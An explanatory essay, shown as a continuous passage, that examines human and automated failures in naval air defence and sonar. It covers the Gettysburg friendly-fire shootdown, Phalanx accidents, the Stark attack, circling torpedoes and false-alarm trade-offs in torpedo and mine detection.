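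A faster order could hardly have saved the first jet. The cruiser launched its second missile about a minute after the first, so to stop the second, a supervisor would have had to hear the warning, believe it and reach the ship within that minute. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation nevertheless concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. For most of the five minutes, both missiles had already been launched and the crew of the third jet was at risk. The Gettysburg held its fire on that aircraft, but the public accounts do not explain why.

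### The captain, the crew and the software

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* quotes their judgment that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy replaced him in January 2025. Eyer, writing before the findings came out, understood this as a change of command, not a dismissal.

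The Gettysburg had also spent little time with the strike group it was defending, operating with it on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea about three days before the incident. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. One strike group official told the investigators that crews never got the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

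The Navy's public summary covers only this side of the story and mentions neither IFF nor software. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

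Senior officers gave more detail when they briefed reporters anonymously the same day. One said that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". He described it as a problem of interoperability, or how the IFF equipment worked with other systems. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, which had exposed a number of faults in the Aegis software. Another officer said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shooting to correct them. That sum covers Aegis faults in general, so it does not show what the IFF repair cost. The work was not complete, and the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog.

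The two explanations are compatible. Software faults can explain why the display was wrong, and poor training and communication can explain why nobody corrected it in time. But they lead to different remedies. Retraining the Gettysburg's crew would not have helped another ship with the same software and a well-trained crew. The Navy applied both remedies and also began 15 training initiatives, but its press release covered only one of the two. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed, although its own article lists malfunctions in the IFF system and the Hawkeye's radar.

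Age does not explain the faults very well either. The Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to complete a deep modernisation that included its air defence equipment, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Eyer believed the Navy had rushed the ship's software. In his account, three kinds of message tended to get stuck in the computers that handle identification: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position broadcasts, and reports from operators who recognise aircraft by their radar emissions.

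He also wrote that the Navy knew the program had faults and did not tell the ship. This conflicts with the assurance from the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory that testers inform the fleet about known limitations, and no public source settles which is right in this case. The answer affects how much blame the captain deserves. The investigators held that he could have understood and mitigated both the equipment faults and the crew's lack of proficiency. That is fair for the symptoms, because his own watchstanders had seen the IFF system fail repeatedly and the ship had not properly reported it. Expecting him to anticipate a hidden software defect would be less fair. Breaking Defense reports that the investigators also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, but the new watch could hardly have corrected for a fault that nobody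 had told them about.

### The Hessen and the silent drone

Ten months earlier, a German frigate had fired at an American drone in the same sea. In February 2024 the Hessen had just arrived to protect merchant ships under a European Union operation when it detected an MQ-9 Reaper with its transponder off. The crew could not identify the drone and asked allied forces nearby whether it was theirs. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) and other reports describe how the frigate fired two long-range missiles after nobody claimed the drone. Both missed. Sources give different dates for the incident, from 24 to 27 February.

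A briefing to the German parliament, quoted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire*, attributed the misses to a technical error in one of the ship's radar systems, which the crew soon corrected. Without that error, the frigate would probably have destroyed an allied drone that it had misidentified.

None of the German accounts describes a fault in the Hessen's identification equipment, which received no reply because the drone was not sending one. The crew also knew that they could not tell whether the drone was dangerous. A German defence ministry spokesman, Michael Stempfle, told reporters that this had been unclear, according to Bruxelles2 (2024). The Hessen's crew were therefore better off than the Gettysburg's watch, who thought their equipment was working. Some part of the American forces had the information that the Germans lacked, but it did not reach the Hessen.

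It is less certain why the frigate's inquiries did not identify the Reaper. According to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*, Stempfle said that other warships in the area did not know the drone's flight plan. Der Spiegel, cited in DW's *German navy almost shot down US drone over Red Sake* (2024), suggested that the drone was on a separate American counter-terrorism mission. The editors of marineforum speculated that the American agency concerned either had no clear picture itself or was not meant to have one, because the drone was flying for another agency. They also hinted that in some operations American ships do not share their data-link picture with certain allies, including Germany. In all of these accounts, the frigate's crew was right to check with others, but the check failed because the people they asked either did not know the answer or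 did not give it.

### Whether another confirmation would have helped

If a navy responds to a mistaken shooting by requiring one more person to approve each launch, the added protection depends on where that person gets their information. If two officers each misjudge one contact in ten, and do so independently, both will be wrong about one contact in a hundred. If both rely only on a display that is wrong about one contact in ten, both will be wrong about one in ten, so the second approval adds delay without preventing any mistakes.

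Anyone in the Gettysburg's combat information centre who had only the display to rely on was in roughly this position. The captain made the decision himself, with a team around him. Another officer who saw the same "unknown" track and also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed would probably have agreed to fire.

Some people had a more accurate picture. The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The Washington Times quotes their reference to "multiple data points" that marked the jets as friendly. Eyer writes that someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or persistently enough to get through. He also describes an operator on the cruiser who identified the jet from its radar emissions, using a sensor independent of the faulty IFF. The operator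 reported this by pressing a button, which sent the message by a route that was not independent of the IFF, and it got stuck in the ship's computers. If he had shouted, he might have stopped the launch.

If Eyer's examples are accurate, a second approval could have helped only if it came from someone with a separate source of information and a reliable way to reach the captain. A call to the carrier before firing might have met that condition. But the Hessen's unanswered query shows that this would not always work, and a ship under attack can't wait long for a reply. The investigators said there was enough time, but they said this in hindsight, knowing that the contacts were not missiles, while the crew had spent the night in a battle with real ones.

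Telling the new watch that the IFF system was faulty would have taken no time at the moment of decision. A warning on the display whenever replies were missing would have alerted the crew more reliably, provided the software could detect its own fault. Either would have made a missing reply from an approaching aircraft much weaker evidence of an attack. The crew would still have had to identify the jets some other way, with a data link that had been failing for weeks and a radar that had only just returned to full coverage.

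## Automatic weapons that hit the wrong target or failed to fire

The Gettysburg's captain had wrong information on his display, but the missiles fired on his order. Some naval weapons need no such order once a crew has switched them on or launched them. They may have only seconds to stop a missile, or they may travel where no operator can reach them. These weapons can fail in two ways. In an unwanted engagement, the weapon attacks something its crew did not mean to attack, such as a friendly aircraft or the crew's own ship. In a missing engagement, it fails to attack something the crew needed it to stop.

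A setting that makes one of these failures rarer tends to make the other more common. Suppose a gun fires at anything approaching faster than a set speed. The Exocet, a French anti-ship missile, flies at about 600 miles per hour, or 520 knots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. An American jet that a Japanese destroyer mistakenly shot down in 1996 was flying at 340 knots, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. With the limit at 300 knots, the gun would fire at both. At 450 knots, it would fire only at the missile, but it would ignore a slow attack drone and still fire at a friendly jet flying faster than that. Raising the limit further would spare more friendly jets but let more weapons through.

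The best limit depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that failing to stop a missile is ten times as bad as destroying a harmless aircraft, and let *p* be the chance that the contact is a missile. Firing is then the better choice when 10 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above one in 11. If the two errors are equally bad, *p* has to be above one in two. Crews can therefore have good reasons to set the same gun differently in battle and in peacetime traffic. Designers of sonar alarms face the same choice. Only better information, such as a camera image of the target, can make both errors rarer at once.

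### Torpedoes that circled back

A Second World War torpedo could turn towards its target after leaving the tube. Amusing Planet's *The Submarine Sunk By Her Own Torpedo* (2019) explains that the crew set a correction, called the gyro angle, before firing. The torpedo ran straight for a short distance, turned to the set bearing and then straightened out. If the steering failed to end the turn, the torpedo continued in a circle back towards the submarine that had fired it.

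This happened to the American submarine USS Tang in the Formosa Strait on the night of 24 October 1944. According to the U.S. Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, which is based largely on the survivors' accounts, the crew spent about an hour on their last two torpedoes, pulling them partly out of the tubes, inspecting the gyroscopes and checking that the steering moved freely. They also pointed the submarine so that neither torpedo would need to turn. The first ran straight towards a damaged transport ship. The second swung sharply left as soon as it came out of the tube, broke the surface and kept turning.

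The crew saw the torpedo circling almost at once because it left a glowing wake, but they had no way to stop it. The Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear. The torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)* lists 87 crew members, and only nine survived. The damage report calls the circular run a malfunction but doesn't identify the part that failed, and the explosion destroyed the torpedo.

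The torpedo's fuze armed only after a run of about 200 yards, which gave some protection against such an accident, but not enough. The torpedo ran for 20 seconds at 29 knots, covering roughly 325 yards, so it was armed when it came back. With an arming distance of 400 yards, it would probably only have dented the Tang. The submarine's other torpedoes that night would still have armed in time, since the nearest target was 600 yards away. But the longer distance would have ruled out closer shots on other patrols, and a torpedo turning in a wider circle could still have armed.

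When the Navy wrote the report, its ordnance bureau was developing a device against circular runs. Such devices measure how far a torpedo has turned from its launch course and disable the torpedo if the turn exceeds a limit. The Tang's crew watched their torpedo turn through 180 degrees, so a limit below that would have disabled it. The device works without recognising a target or waiting for a person to react. Its limit must be set sensibly, because a torpedo homing on a dodging submarine may need to turn hard. A 1907 treaty had already required torpedoes to become harmless after missing their mark, but the Tang's torpedo was dangerous long before it could have reached its target.

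American submarines fired at least 30 torpedoes that ran in circles during the war, according to Amusing Planet, and two of them killed people, one fired by the Tang and the other by USS Tullibee in March 1944. The damage report on the Tullibee says only that there is evidence that a circling torpedo was the cause, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* lists the type of torpedo as unknown. The same history says that the Navy never completely cured the circling of its Mark 14 torpedo, although no submarine is known to have been lost to a circling Mark 14. The Tang was carrying the newer, electric Mark 18. The true number of circling torpedoes is probably higher than 30, because a crew that sank with its submarine could not report what had hit it. Calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of torpedoes fired. The Tang fired 24 on its last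 patrol, and 22 hit enemy ships.

### How the Phalanx selects a target

The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a gun used as a last defense against missiles, on a ship in 1980. According to a US Navy fact file, it is the only close-in weapon in service that can carry out the whole sequence by itself, from searching for a target to checking whether it was destroyed.

A search radar on the gun mount scans for approaching objects. The computer works out each object's speed and course and uses them to assess whether it threatens the ship. A second radar then follows the object and aims the gun. In automatic mode, the gun then opens fire without further instruction, while in manual mode the system recommends firing and an operator has to give the command. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the radar then follows both the bullets and the target so that the computer can correct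 the aim. Finally, the system assesses whether it has destroyed the target.

The gun also has a stand-by setting, in which it is switched on but not ready to engage. Crews and reporters sometimes confuse this with manual mode, in which the operator has a recommendation to act on.

Firing the gun manually takes a few seconds longer than letting it fire automatically. The gun can destroy a missile within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. An Exocet covers a mile in six seconds, so an operator who takes three seconds to notice the recommendation to fire and press the button has used half the time available for shooting.

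None of these steps establishes whose aircraft is approaching. A friendly jet flying fast and low towards the ship can look much like a threat. Later versions have cameras that let an operator see the target, which The War Zone describes as useful for avoiding friendly fire.

### Accidents with the Phalanx

On 11 October 1989 the American amphibious ships USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima were taking part in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from the El Paso's Phalanx gun killed the Iwo Jima's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured another sailor. The Navy's first statements did not establish whether whole rounds or fragments had struck them, or whether the gun had opened fire by itself or on an operator's command, so it is uncertain how much the automation contributed to the accident. In either mode, a gun that fires thousands of rounds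 a minute endangers anyone beyond its target, and the surest protection is to keep other ships out of the line of fire.

Two years later, in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the battleship USS Missouri. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the crew switched its four Phalanxes from stand-by to automatic engagement, but the guns did not fire. Decoys confused the missile's guidance. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, the missile passed close behind the battleship, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down.

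Lists of Phalanx accidents often include this night because the frigate USS Jarrett is said to have hit the Missouri with its Phalanx. The War Zone says the Jarrett did not fire the gun at the missile, which was out of range, so if it did hit the battleship, it must have been shooting at something else. The evidence from the Missouri's own guns is firmer. Their crew had enough warning to change the setting, and the change did not cause the guns to fire a burst at the nearest friendly ship.

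On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was exercising with the US Navy west of Hawaii. An American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun to shoot at, but the gun hit the aircraft. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew picked them up.

Japanese defence officials initially said that the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane, and that something had gone wrong, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). But that October, Japanese investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, according to the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). They also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake.

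The exercise was meant to test how quickly the crew could respond, which may help explain the early order. It is unclear how early the order was, because officials disagreed about the length of the tow cable. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, or about 23 seconds at the jet's speed, which would have given a crew time to let the plane pass. A Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which would put the target just over half a second behind the jet and make the arrangement dangerous even if the officer had waited.

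The press account of the investigation does not give the gun's mode. The order was a command to shoot if the gun was in manual, and may have been a command to let it engage if it was in automatic. In either case, a person started the firing and the gun tracked and hit the aircraft in front of it, so having a human decide when to fire did not protect the aviators.

### The Stark's silent gun

The frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987 when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at it. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew. The Stark did not fire a shot. According to the redacted report of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation (U.S. Navy, 2018), the ship's Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun, was in stand-by throughout the attack.

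The captain, Glenn Brindel, had given reporters a different account three days afterwards. He said the crew had been switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. He said he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The investigators found that neither the officer in charge of the combat information centre nor the senior fire-control technician had even put the gun into manual.

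Brindel's worry about harmless aircraft is a reason to use manual mode, but it does not explain why the gun stayed in stand-by while a fighter approached. In manual mode, the gun would still have recommended firing at a missile. Pentagon sources told the Los Angeles Times that even in that mode the system's radar should have sounded an alarm.

A more ordinary reason was that nobody was at the gun's controls. The operator had left for the toilet at about 8.50 p.m. with the senior technician's permission, but neither man told the officer in charge. The radar picked up the Mirage at 8.58. At about 9.05 it turned towards the Stark from 32.5 miles away, and no one in the combat information centre noticed. The officer in charge saw the change of course at about 9.07, the same minute the pilot fired the first missile. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew at first took for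 a ship. When the lookout finally shouted that a missile was coming, the warning reached a sailor in the combat information centre but not the officer. The first missile struck at about 9.09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

The Stark also carried a receiver designed to recognise the radar of an incoming missile. An analysis by the U.S. Naval Institute reports that its main operator had turned off the audible warning because, he later said, it went off too easily and distracted him. It is unclear whether the receiver detected the Exocets, but if it did, the crew would not have heard the warning.

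Automatic mode alone might not have protected the Stark. The U.S. Naval Institute judged that the Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic mode and the ship had turned side-on to the attack. The missiles came from ahead and to the left, close to the edge of the area the gun could cover, and the Stark never changed course. The crew had last fired the gun on 22 March, and a calibration firing was overdue. They wrongly believed they could do one only in an approved gunnery area.

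A badly connected wire had also caused the gun to fail one of its tests occasionally. Brindel knew of the fault but had been advised that the gun could still operate. The U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was out of order. The public copy of the investigation redacts the investigators' opinions, so it does not show what they thought the gun could have done. Automatic mode would have given the ship a chance it did not otherwise have, but nobody can reliably estimate that chance.

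Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach differently. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited, they turned the ship side-on, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Mirage never turned towards them. These steps reduced the risk of failing to engage an attacker, while leaving the decision to shoot for later.

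### Whether manual control is the safe choice

Brindel had a reasonable case for caution. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and the U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 Iraqi attack missions in the previous nine months, with 40 ships struck, none of them American warships. Based on this history alone, the chance that an Iraqi aircraft was about to attack the ship was far below the one in 11 in the example above. A gun that fired at every Iraqi aircraft within reach would have shot down one that posed no threat to the ship before it stopped an attack.

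In response to Brindel, industry sources cited in the Los Angeles Times said that a crew can program the Phalanx to look only for certain things, such as an object moving at the speed of a rocket, and that this works in either mode. A contact a mile away, skimming the sea towards the ship at 520 knots, is much more likely to be a missile than the average Iraqi flight was. A speed filter would have resolved much of Brindel's objection, though it would not protect every friendly pilot, since some jets fly that fast.

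Manual control also depends on someone being at the console, knowing that an attack is possible and acting within seconds. The Stark did not meet these conditions. An essay in War on the Rocks applies Montgomery's argument about Aegis, that a human in the loop can be too slow, to ship self-defence systems. The argument is most convincing for a gun with a range of about a mile.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) study 28 air-defence systems and argue that decades of automation have gradually weakened people's control over particular uses of force. On this view, an operator may keep a formal role but lose the ability to exercise real judgement.

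The Phalanx supports part of each argument. An operator in manual mode who has six seconds and only the gun's recommendation to go on can do little but agree or hesitate. Bode and Watts describe this loss of control, and requiring a button press does not fix it. Like a second approval on the Gettysburg, the button press is more useful when the operator has a separate source of information. A radio call from the pilot could have given the Yugiri's gunnery officer such a source, but he gave the order without one.

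People have more time to contribute before the missile is close. They can decide which waters call for automatic mode, set the speed at which the gun reacts and keep friendly aircraft away from it. With enough warning, they can also switch modes as a threat develops, as the Missouri's crew did. The Stark had the Mirage on radar for about 11 minutes before the first missile hit, which was enough time to bring back an operator and change a setting, but the crew did not use that time. A crew that first learns of an attack when a missile is a mile away does not have time to make these changes.

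In 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely was nearly in that position in the Red Sea. American ships had been shooting down Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, a distance of at least 48 seconds at an Exocet's speed. One missile got close enough that the Gravely's crew needed the Phalanx, which destroyed it. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that officials would not discuss how, so the case confirms the value of the gun but not of a particular mode.

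Thirty-seven people died when the Stark's Phalanx did not engage, while the accidents on the El Paso and the Yugiri together killed one person and destroyed an aircraft. These losses do not settle the question either, because crews often kept the Phalanx out of automatic for fear that it would hit the wrong target, and that caution may be one reason so few unwanted engagements are on record. The gun's short range also limits the harm it can do. An Aegis cruiser's missiles have the range to hit a passing airliner, so a rule that makes sense for the Phalanx could be reckless for them.

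## False alarms and missed detections in automated sonar

A ship listening for torpedoes has poorer evidence than the Phalanx, which uses radar to track objects in the air, because the sea also carries noise from waves, animals, other vessels and the ship itself. Automated sonar can raise a false alarm when no target is present, or miss a target that is there. Between 2014 and 2017, five American aircraft carriers deployed with an automatic torpedo alarm. The Navy stopped developing it in 2018 without establishing how often it would raise false alarms in busy waters.

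### How sound becomes an alert

Passive sonar only listens, while active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. A passive system often listens through a towed array, a row of underwater microphones on a long cable behind the ship.

The computers first filter the sound. They add the microphones' signals together with small delays, so that sound from one direction builds up and sound from elsewhere partly cancels, and they pick out the frequencies that torpedo engines and propellers produce. The software then applies a threshold and discards anything that does not rise far enough above the background. It links the remaining detections into tracks, which helps distinguish a torpedo, whose direction changes smoothly over a series of detections, from a breaking wave, which leaves an isolated blip. Finally, the software compares each track with known torpedo characteristics and sounds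 an alert if the match is close enough.

According to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, the Torpedo Warning System on US aircraft carriers combined sound from a towed array with data from the ship's radar, and sent tracks and alerts to consoles on the bridge and in the combat centre. Radar can help reduce false alarms because a noise from the direction of a merchant ship probably comes from that ship. The software also prepared settings for launching an interceptor, a small torpedo designed to destroy other torpedoes, but an operator had to order the launch.

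The software therefore reports a torpedo only if it is loud enough to pass the first threshold and typical enough to pass the classifier. A trained operator watching the sound on a screen may notice a faint torpedo that the software has not reported.

### The trade between the two errors

Detection probability is the share of real targets that set off an alert, and false-alarm probability is the share of harmless contacts that do. The Navy uses both measures when it buys software. In a notice reposted by SAM Daily (2012), it invited companies to propose programs for classifying contacts from a helicopter's mine detector. It wanted the software to recognise 95 per cent of the mines in a test set, and said it might also ask companies to demonstrate the software's false-alarm probability.

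Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics with roots in radar research, describes how the two measures depend on each other. Suppose that the software gives every contact a score for how much it sounds like a torpedo. The scores of harmless contacts form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of torpedoes form a curve of the same shape around a higher average, *d*. The system sounds an alert whenever a score exceeds the threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

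false-alarm probability = 1 − Φ(*t*)

detection probability = 1 − Φ(*t* − *d*)

The figures in the table are invented. They are based on a *d* of 3.97 and a system that examines a million contacts, 100 of which are torpedoes.

| Threshold | Detection probability | False-alarm probability | Torpedoes detected | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
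| 2.33 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 3.09 | 81% | 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 3.72 | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37% |

Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 eliminates 90% of false alerts, but the system then misses 19 torpedoes instead of five. Reducing both errors requires a larger *d*, meaning that the system can better distinguish torpedoes from harmless contacts. A better array, a quieter ship or a better classifier could each increase *d*.

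### Why most alerts can be false

A system that detects 95 per cent of torpedoes and gives false alarms on only 1 per cent of harmless contacts sounds reliable. Yet in the table, fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts is real. The calculation is:

(0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

The system is still informative, since an alert raises the chance that a contact is a torpedo from one in 10,000 to about one in 106. Most alerts are false because torpedoes are so rare. If a war began and one contact in 100 was a torpedo, about half of the same system's alerts would be correct.

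A crew that hears 105 false alerts for each real one has good reason to stop trusting them. An operator who dismissed every alert would be right 99 times in 100, and in peacetime might never face a torpedo attack that exposed the mistake. The crew may also start checking each alert before acting on it, which delays the response to a real one. Or someone may silence the alarm, as an operator on the Stark did.

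Ignoring the alerts could still be a mistake. By the reasoning used earlier for the Phalanx, a crew should respond to an alert with a one-in-106 chance of being real if missing a torpedo is more than 105 times as bad as responding for nothing. On a ship with thousands of people aboard, missing a torpedo is probably that much worse than a needless turn that interrupts flying for a few minutes. Launching an interceptor at every alert would be impractical. DOT&E reported that the USS Dwight D. Eisenhower deployed with only eight. A crew could sensibly turn the ship on a weak alert and save the interceptors for a strong one.

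### The carriers' Torpedo Warning System

The U.S. Navy had been working on a way to destroy incoming torpedoes for more than ten years when the South Korean warship Cheonan sank in March 2010. The Navy then sped up the work and decided to protect aircraft carriers and supply ships first, instead of destroyers. In March 2013 it installed a prototype on the carrier USS George H. W. Bush.

The prototype spent about 142 hours at sea that year, over five tests off Virginia. In two of those tests, the Navy gave it 16 chances to detect an exercise torpedo. For the last test, in November, the Navy added civilian acoustics specialists to watch the displays and warn the crew. DOT&E found that this improved detection, and recommended testing the system again once a member of the ship's crew had taken over the job.

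Two years later, DOT&E credited the specialists with most of the system's ability to detect torpedoes and raise alerts. In tests in July 2016, a trained operator had to raise the alarm by hand when the automatic alert came late or not at all. By then the contractor's staff were going to sea with the carriers to run the equipment and train sailors.

The tests are therefore better evidence of how a machine and an expert perform together than of how the automation performs alone. The acoustics specialists could examine the sound in more detail than an alert conveys. Unlike the people who might have corrected the Gettysburg's display, however, they had no separate source of information, so a broken array would have prevented both them and the software from detecting anything.

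Adding specialists can improve detection even if they are no better than the software at telling torpedoes from other noises. Suppose that the software and an operator each detect 70 per cent of torpedoes and each raise false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless contacts, and that their errors are independent. If either can raise the alarm, the ship detects 91 per cent of torpedoes, but its false-alarm probability rises to about 2 per cent. If both must agree, false alarms fall to one contact in 10,000, but the ship detects only 49 per cent of torpedoes. Specialists could both raise alarms that the software had missed and reject its false ones. The tests showed a benefit from the first, but DOT&E repeatedly noted that it did not know whether an operator would also reduce false alarms, because the test areas offered too few chances for false alarms to occur.

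### What the torpedo tests could not show

The shortage of false-alarm data lasted until the end of the project. In October 2017 the Navy fitted the system to a cargo ship, USNS Benavidez, and tested it on a range off British Columbia. The system raised no false alerts, but the range and the waters around it were largely clear of other ships, which DOT&E said made it difficult to judge how many it would have raised in a crowded shipping lane.

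The test was also short, with the active sonar running for a little over 45 hours. Even if those waters had been as noisy as a shipping lane, that long without a false alert would not rule out an average of one every 15 hours, or 11 a week, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The same caution applies to the successful detections. The Navy and its contractors completed eight test events that month. A system that misses three torpedoes in ten would still have about a one-in-17 chance of detecting every torpedo in eight single-torpedo runs. DOT&E judged that there were enough runs to demonstrate a capability and identify problems, but too few to establish how the system would perform in other realistic conditions.

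The crews also knew that torpedoes were coming. In May 2013 they had ten chances to detect one in about 20 hours, an average of one every two hours. Safety rules made the November test so structured that operators could concentrate on detecting torpedoes and firing interceptors. On a real deployment, they might watch for months without encountering a torpedo. Such tests can measure how well a prepared crew responds, but they provide little evidence of how a crew responds after weeks of false alarms.

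The test torpedoes were also unrealistic. The Navy used older American torpedoes and training targets, and ran them deeper than most enemy torpedoes would run, to avoid hitting the ship. Torpedoes are harder to detect near the surface because sound behaves differently there. In 2016 DOT&E suspected that in some conditions the substitutes were louder than most real threats, which would have made the detection results too favourable. A year later it said they could be louder or quieter, because nobody had measured their noise at the right depth. DOT&E suggested that the Navy could test safely near the surface by towing the array from a ship with a shallower hull.

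Deployments could have supplied some of the missing evidence. According to DOT&E, the Bush's deployment from February to November 2014 helped identify the causes of false alerts. DOT&E wanted any software changes based on recordings from that deployment to be tested with torpedoes and sources of false alarms present together. Software that filters out more ship noise may also filter out a torpedo running close to a ship, and a test with only one kind of sound would not reveal this.

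Later deployments produced little data because the crews of the USS Theodore Roosevelt and the USS Harry S. Truman rarely put their arrays in the water. In fiscal 2017, carrier operations again kept the arrays out of the water for most of the time at sea. The Navy had sent prototypes to sea to give carriers some protection early, but this slowed the project by leaving the contractor without a complete system to work on. DOT&E judged that fielding the prototypes had delayed the full capability by three to four years while providing only a very limited one.

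The Navy cut funding for its Surface Ship Torpedo Defense programme in 2016 and suspended development in September 2018. In its final assessment, *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System*, the test office DOT&E concluded that sailors, with contractors' help, had successfully raised alerts in "simple and structured scenarios", but that the effect of false alerts was unknown. According to Defense Daily, the Navy's top acquisition official later said the programme, which had cost more than $700 million, was cancelled because it performed poorly.

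The War Zone's *Sailors on U.S. Navy carriers are still training to use unreliable anti-torpedo* says the test office found that the system still produced many false positives. The public assessment does not support that. False alarms may have been frequent, and the classified reports may give a rate, but the published tests took place where few were likely.

### Torpedo warnings on cruisers and destroyers

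American cruisers and destroyers have a different system, the AN/SQQ-89A, which processes sound from hull sonar, a towed array and floating buoys. It warns crews of torpedoes and helps them hunt submarines. It remains in service, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin to provide counter-mine and anti-torpedo AN/SQQ-89A(V)15 undersea warfare* describes a further order.

According to DOT&E's *AN/SQQ-89A(V)15 Integrated Undersea Warfare (USW) Combat System Suite*, the system's ACB-11 version did not meet the Navy's standards for detecting torpedoes in fiscal 2017. The testers used American exercise torpedoes. A year later, DOT&E reported that the same version met the standards against "a limited set of torpedoes". The Navy expected a later version, ACB-19, to meet them against the rest.

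These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the earlier one was preliminary and the later one still implies a shortfall against some torpedoes. The size of that shortfall is unknown because the public reports give neither the standards nor the scores. The expected date of the remedy also slipped. In 2017 the Navy was relying on changes in ACB-15 to improve torpedo detection.

Here too, the Navy had no realistic torpedo to test with. DOT&E asked the Navy's acquisition chief in January 2013 to address this, and repeated the request in June 2015. In September 2017, the Navy began developing a substitute to imitate an enemy torpedo's sound and behaviour, but planned to deliver only one prototype. The Navy also had no stand-in for the midget and coastal diesel submarines that a ship might face near land, so the sonar remained untested against them.

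The towed array is the suite's main sensor for torpedo warnings, and slow repairs often left ships without a working one. Detection probability applies only while the system is operating. If an array detects 90 per cent of torpedoes but is available only 70 per cent of the time, and no other sensor makes up for it, the ship has a 63 per cent chance of a warning. An array that is out of service also raises no false alarms, so a crew that judged its sonar by the number of false alarms might think the sonar was performing well.

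DOT&E reported in fiscal 2020 that its assessment was largely unchanged and that the array's availability was still low, despite some improvement. Its latest annual survey, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), has no chapter on the AN/SQQ-89A, so it does not show whether newer versions have closed the gap. Limited testing is also common in other military systems. In the same report, DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations of military systems, and listed safety restrictions and unrealistic conditions among the reasons for the shortfalls.

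### The laser mine detector's false contacts

The Airborne Laser Mine Detection System, which uses light instead of sound, provides clearer public evidence of excessive false alarms. It is carried by a helicopter and searches for mines floating or moored near the surface. It has the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections as sonar, although a false alarm usually wastes a mine-hunting crew's time rather than forcing a split-second decision.

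In trials that began in 2012, the detector failed the Navy's requirement for "False Classification Density", a limit on how many harmless objects it may label as mine-like in a given area. DOT&E confirmed the failure in May 2013. From the same trials, DOT&E found that the detector also fell short of the detection probability the Navy wanted over the required range of depths. Adjusting the threshold can't solve both problems when they occur together.

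The Navy responded by flying over the same water more than once. Keeping only the contacts that appear on every pass has an effect like requiring the software and an operator to agree. False contacts become much rarer, but the crew also misses some mines. The method works well against chance effects such as glints on the water, but poorly against a drifting barrel, which may look like a mine every time.

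In favourable conditions in 2015, the detector met its detection requirements, and extra passes reduced false contacts to an acceptable level but made the search longer. DOT&E warned that in other conditions, many false contacts could slow the search or force the crew to wait for better water conditions.

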